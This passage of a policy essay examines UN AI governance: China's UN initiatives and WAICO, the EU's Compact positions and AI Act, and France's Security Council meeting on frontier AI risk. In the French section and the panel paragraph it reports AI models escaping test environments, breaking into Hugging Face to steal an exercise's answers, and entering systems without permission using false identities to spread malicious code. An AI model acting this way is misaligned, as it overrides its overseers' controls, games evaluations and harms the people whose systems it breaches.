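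### China's initiatives and its influence

China began to build its own position before the Compact was finished. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, a little over three months after it adopted the American one on trustworthy AI. China had chosen the subject on which it could most easily lead developing countries. China and Zambia also chair a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building at the UN. The group's May 2026 meeting drew more than 120 representatives, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026).

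In July 2025 China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later 29 countries signed its founding convention in Shanghai. According to China Daily (2026), China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the organization would complement the UN's work through training, policy dialogue and technical cooperation, and that China still saw the UN as "the main channel and the main platform" for governing AI.

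Fu repeated this in the Security Council on 23 September 2026, at a meeting on the risks of advanced AI. 尚 and 谭 reported that he opposed exclusive technology blocs and pressure on countries to take sides, and said that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He also called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI risks, and for a global framework with broad support. Kratsios warned against global governance at the same meeting, so the United States and China directly opposed each other on this question.

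Five days later a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new AI dialogue with Washington marked a shift towards the American model. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the UN should be the main channel and that China was "at the same time" willing to talk to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The two parts of his answer are consistent, because a bilateral channel for incidents can exist alongside a global forum. He did not directly address the reporter's other question, whether the bilateral dialogue could be a sufficient framework for the world. China kept the "main channel" phrase after the Shenzhen summit, and Fu used it again in the Council on 24 November, as Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported.

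Critics argue that this line mainly serves China's own influence, and there is good evidence that it does so at least partly. In Geneva the Chinese ambassador, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being coerced to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Any buyer would want that right, but the argument also helps Chinese suppliers when Washington presses its partners to avoid Chinese technology. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes how a large Chinese delegation used the ITU's AI summit in Geneva that same week to promote free Chinese models to ministers from countries including Pakistan and Zambia. Chinese companies had already helped shape UN facial recognition standards, which many developing countries adopted. The US State Department told Capelouto that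 Chinese offers of partnership "give way to dependency on Chinese infrastructure".

Developing countries may still gain from the offer. At a Chinese briefing in July, a Zambian diplomat said access to computing power was the main constraint for most African countries, and that the promises made in Shanghai were therefore "of real consequence". Pakistan's ambassador welcomed WAICO and said developing countries need finished products and also the data, models and tools to build AI themselves. Relying on American technology is also risky. In June 2026, sudden US export controls on Anthropic's models disrupted companies and governments abroad.

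Governments that take Chinese help do not always follow China's lead. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network, funded by Chinese state loans. But the head of the country's technology commission told Capelouto that America "leads the pack", and he is developing a national model that local start-ups can build with either American or Chinese AI. Cameroon is piloting a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Few African countries have joined WAICO, and speakers at the Brookings discussion considered it more about appearances than clear commitments.

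China is using the UN to gain influence, but that does not mean it is using the G77. The bloc has its own reasons for wanting a leading UN role and technology transfer, and its members can use Chinese models without accepting Chinese leadership. The more practical danger for them is that Chinese companies have no obligation to keep supplying the models. The Brookings participants thought that China had built capacity abroad more through open models than through diplomatic commitments, and noted that commercial pressure was already leading Chinese companies to release models in stages.

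## The European Union and its AI Act

The EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024, seven weeks before the Summit of the Future. European diplomats negotiated the Compact while EU legislators were finishing the Act. A UN text could support the law or give its opponents language to cite against it.

### What the EU asked for

The EU's 27 members agree on joint statements at the UN, and one diplomat delivers them. On 12 February 2024, Stavros Lambrinidis, head of the EU delegation in New York, set out seven priorities. The first, according to *EU Statement* (2024) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, was a Compact based on human rights, online as well as offline. He also wanted an open and neutral internet, with the Internet Governance Forum as the main place to discuss it. Digital Watch reported that at the end of the month the EU asked the drafters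 to build human rights into every part of the text and, like many other delegations, to use existing bodies before creating new ones.

These requests are connected. If only governments decide how the internet works, a government that blocks websites has the same vote as one that doesn't, and the engineers who run the network have no vote.

Lambrinidis was blunter on 1 July 2024, five days after the co-facilitators issued Rev 2. In the speech, reproduced in the EU Delegation to Albania's *EU Statement* (2024), he regretted the draft's weaker references to human rights. He asked for stronger wording on a service through which the UN human rights office would advise on digital technology. He said the EU could not support "centralized multilateral structures that marginalise the multi-stakeholder approach". He was willing to discuss the scientific panel but did not see the "added-value" of an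 AI fund, which he thought would take scarce money from existing programmes.

Ten days later the co-facilitators put forward Rev 3, without the fund. The timing is consistent with European pressure, though other donors may have objected too. Lambrinidis's objection is partly reasonable, because if aid budgets are fixed, a new fund would mostly redirect existing aid. But he did not name an existing programme that paid for computing power or training data, as the fund was meant to.

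In its written contribution of March 2023, the EU also expected the Compact to address lethal autonomous weapons and leave decisions about lethal force to human beings (European Union, 2023), but governments limited the Compact to non-military uses.

### How the AI Act works

The Act regulates AI mainly by use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring and manipulating people through techniques they cannot perceive. Systems that pose significant risks to safety or rights, for example in hiring or credit, count as high-risk. Their developers must use good data, document the system, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most other systems face few or no new requirements. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, which have too many uses to regulate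 this way. Developers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful ones must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The bans have applied since February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 and the transparency rules since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties, which were meant to be the core of the law, were due to apply on that date too, but the EU deferred them by 16 months in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, as Tanner and colleagues report. Most developers of high-risk systems therefore have until December 2027 to comply.

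### UN rules or UN approval

In 2023 the EU wanted something close to an endorsement of the Act. In its contribution, it described the Act's tiers one by one and said it "expects this approach to be reflected in the Global Digital Compact". The quoted sentence follows a passage about human-centric and balanced AI, so "this approach" could mean the tiers or only the values behind them. The EU had also presented the Act and its data protection law as "new standard-setting rules", according to IAPP's *EU seeks global recognition of digital regulations*, which summarizes a Euractiv report.

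The EU then asked for less. In December 2023, EU diplomats told the UN that the Act "goes in that direction", meaning towards AI that respects human rights and complements human labour (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2023). Lambrinidis cited it as an example of balanced regulation in February 2024 but did not mention it on 1 July. A text that praised one party's legislation probably had little chance of consensus, and the adopted Compact does not name the Act.

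The EU did not ask the UN to write rules for AI developers in any of these statements. The EU also has detailed laws on data, and Lambrinidis refused to support any intergovernmental framework in that area. In EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) of 19 June, Daphné Barbotte of the EU delegation reminded the Scientific Panel's co-chairs that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards, or prescribe policy".

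The EU wanted interoperability, so that a company could show several regulators the same evidence. Barbotte gave the fullest account on 14 May, in another EEAS *EU Statement* (2026). She wanted compatible rules, built on "existing binding frameworks", to stop companies from moving risky work to the country with the weakest law. She also proposed a baseline of binding principles, notably human rights law, and shared methods for auditing and certifying high-risk systems.

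Little of this needs a new treaty, since human rights law already binds the states that have accepted it. But building on existing binding frameworks favours governments that have them. "High-risk" is already a category in the Act, so common audits on these lines would require less adjustment in Europe than elsewhere. Barbotte's statement that trust could not rest on self-assessment alone goes further than the Act, which lets most developers of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit assess their own compliance.

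The EU seems to have wanted the UN to agree on principles the EU already applied, and to avoid any UN text that others could cite against its law. It did not simply ask everyone to copy the Act. Barbotte said contributions from outside the EU and OECD would be especially welcome, and mentioned the African Union's AI strategy and the frameworks of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

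### Does the Compact carry European rules abroad?

Some observers expect other countries to follow the Act. Barichella (2025), writing for the Jacques Delors Institute, thought it could become "a global benchmark". Yadav (2025), in *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, called it a potential template for other states but criticized its rigid categories. The Compact could help the Act spread. When governments agree at the UN to a "risk-based approach", ministries drafting laws may look for an existing example, and the Act is an obvious choice.

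The EU asked for the phrase "risk-based", and it is in the adopted text. But the Biden administration also asked for it, with a voluntary framework in mind, and *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) treats risk-based regulation as the dominant strategy worldwide. Delegations could all accept the phrase because it leaves open whether any measures are mandatory. If anything, the drafting history points away from EU influence, because safety standards and risk management, which are close to what the Act requires, were both dropped from the sentence on compatible approaches before adoption.

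European rules spread mainly through trade. A company that wants European customers has to comply wherever it is based, and may find it cheaper to build one product for every market. This would happen without the Compact. A government that cited the Compact when adopting the Act's risk tiers would be better evidence of the Compact's influence, but the EU gave no such example in its Geneva statement. Until December 2027, that government would also be copying duties for high-risk systems that the EU had not yet applied.

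### The EU on the panel and the dialogue

When the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 in August 2025, Denmark's delegate said for the EU that the consensus "sends a strong signal to the world" that the UN is still relevant to fast-moving technology, the United Nations reported. He expected the panel and the dialogue to build countries' capacity through shared knowledge and experience. This is a much less demanding idea of capacity-building than the G77's, which includes technology transfer. At the launch of the dialogue a month later, the EU called the UN "an appropriate forum" for dealing with emerging technologies in its *EU statement*. That wording leaves room for the OECD, the G7 and the EU's own institutions, whereas China calls the UN the main channel.

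In February 2026, Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries after the vote on the panel, and called on the experts to uphold their independence. Barbotte returned to the subject in June, asking how the panel managed conflicts of interest when many members had links to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. She also asked how it would respond to events between annual reports, and suggested short briefs on subjects such as cybersecurity and children. Such briefs would restore part of the early-warning function that the co-facilitators had cut in 2024. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel did publish an account in September of AI agents escaping their test environments.

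Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general for digital policy, spoke for the EU in Geneva. In EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he warned of a "race to the bottom" in which developers pursue technical advances whatever the consequences. He presented the EU's rules as experience to share and stressed that they apply only where the risk is too high. He also spent much of the speech on supercomputers, data centres and an "AI-first approach", promoting European industry as well as regulation.

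Three EU members helped to run the process. Sweden co-facilitated the Compact, Spain did the same for Resolution 79/325, and Estonia co-chaired the first dialogue. Such chairs act for the UN's whole membership, and each of these shared the job with a developing country. The EU's complaints suggest that the three did not favour it. Lambrinidis criticized a draft that Sweden's ambassador had helped to write. On 8 April 2026, in another *EU Statement* (EEAS, 2026), the EU objected that the programme proposed by Estonia and El Salvador gave too much time to plenaries and included duplicate sessions on interoperability, a subject the EU wanted to promote.

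### France takes frontier AI to the Security Council

France has a permanent seat on the Security Council and held its presidency in September 2026. The Council had discussed AI before, first under a British presidency in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The meeting that France convened on 23 September was the first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

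The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). In July, OpenAI models had got past the barriers between them and the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise they were working on. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and used false identities to try to spread malicious code. France also argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's remit.

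The AI Act is not much help with the Hugging Face case because it largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was still testing the models that escaped. This gap gave France a practical reason to look beyond EU law.

Barrot invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to speak, along with Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel. Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards to measure capabilities and risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to assess the most capable systems (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger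 governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

Barrot urged governments to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to 尚 and 谭. Russia's delegate wanted each state to set its own controls and any dialogue to take place between governments. The United States warned against global governance, while China supported a global framework.

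Barrot later described the meeting as the first step in an "irreversible" effort to regulate AI internationally. That is optimistic, since the meeting was a briefing and the United States or Russia could veto any resolution that followed. France was also speaking for itself, and its proposal went further than the EU's joint statements. So did the call for a global oversight body that Germany backed the same week.

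### Agreements outside the UN, and rules at home

The EU has been more willing to accept binding international commitments in smaller groups. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU signed that day. Governments that ratify it must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed under the Biden administration. The convention is weaker on companies, because governments have some choice in how they apply it to the private sector, and it does not cover national defence. In its 2023 contribution, the EU described the non-European countries in the talks as "sharing the same values", and those shared values are one reason the talks could produce a treaty.

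The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, includes companies but is much looser. Its signatories are six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

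This record exposes the EU to the criticism that it discusses AI at the UN but makes its rules at home. A Kenyan company that wants to sell a hiring tool in Germany will have to follow the Act, although Kenya had no vote on it. At the UN, where Kenya does have a vote, the EU opposed centralized structures and questioned the fund. The EU also relies little on the UN for access to technology, having joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, in June 2026.

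The EU has a good argument for making its own AI rules. Every government regulates what companies sell in its market, and Kenya can do the same. A UN text needs the consent of governments that want very different things. If the EU had waited for the UN to regulate AI, Europeans would have had less protection and Kenyans no more than they have now. But this argument doesn't apply to funding, because the EU could have paid into an AI fund without giving up any control over its own law.
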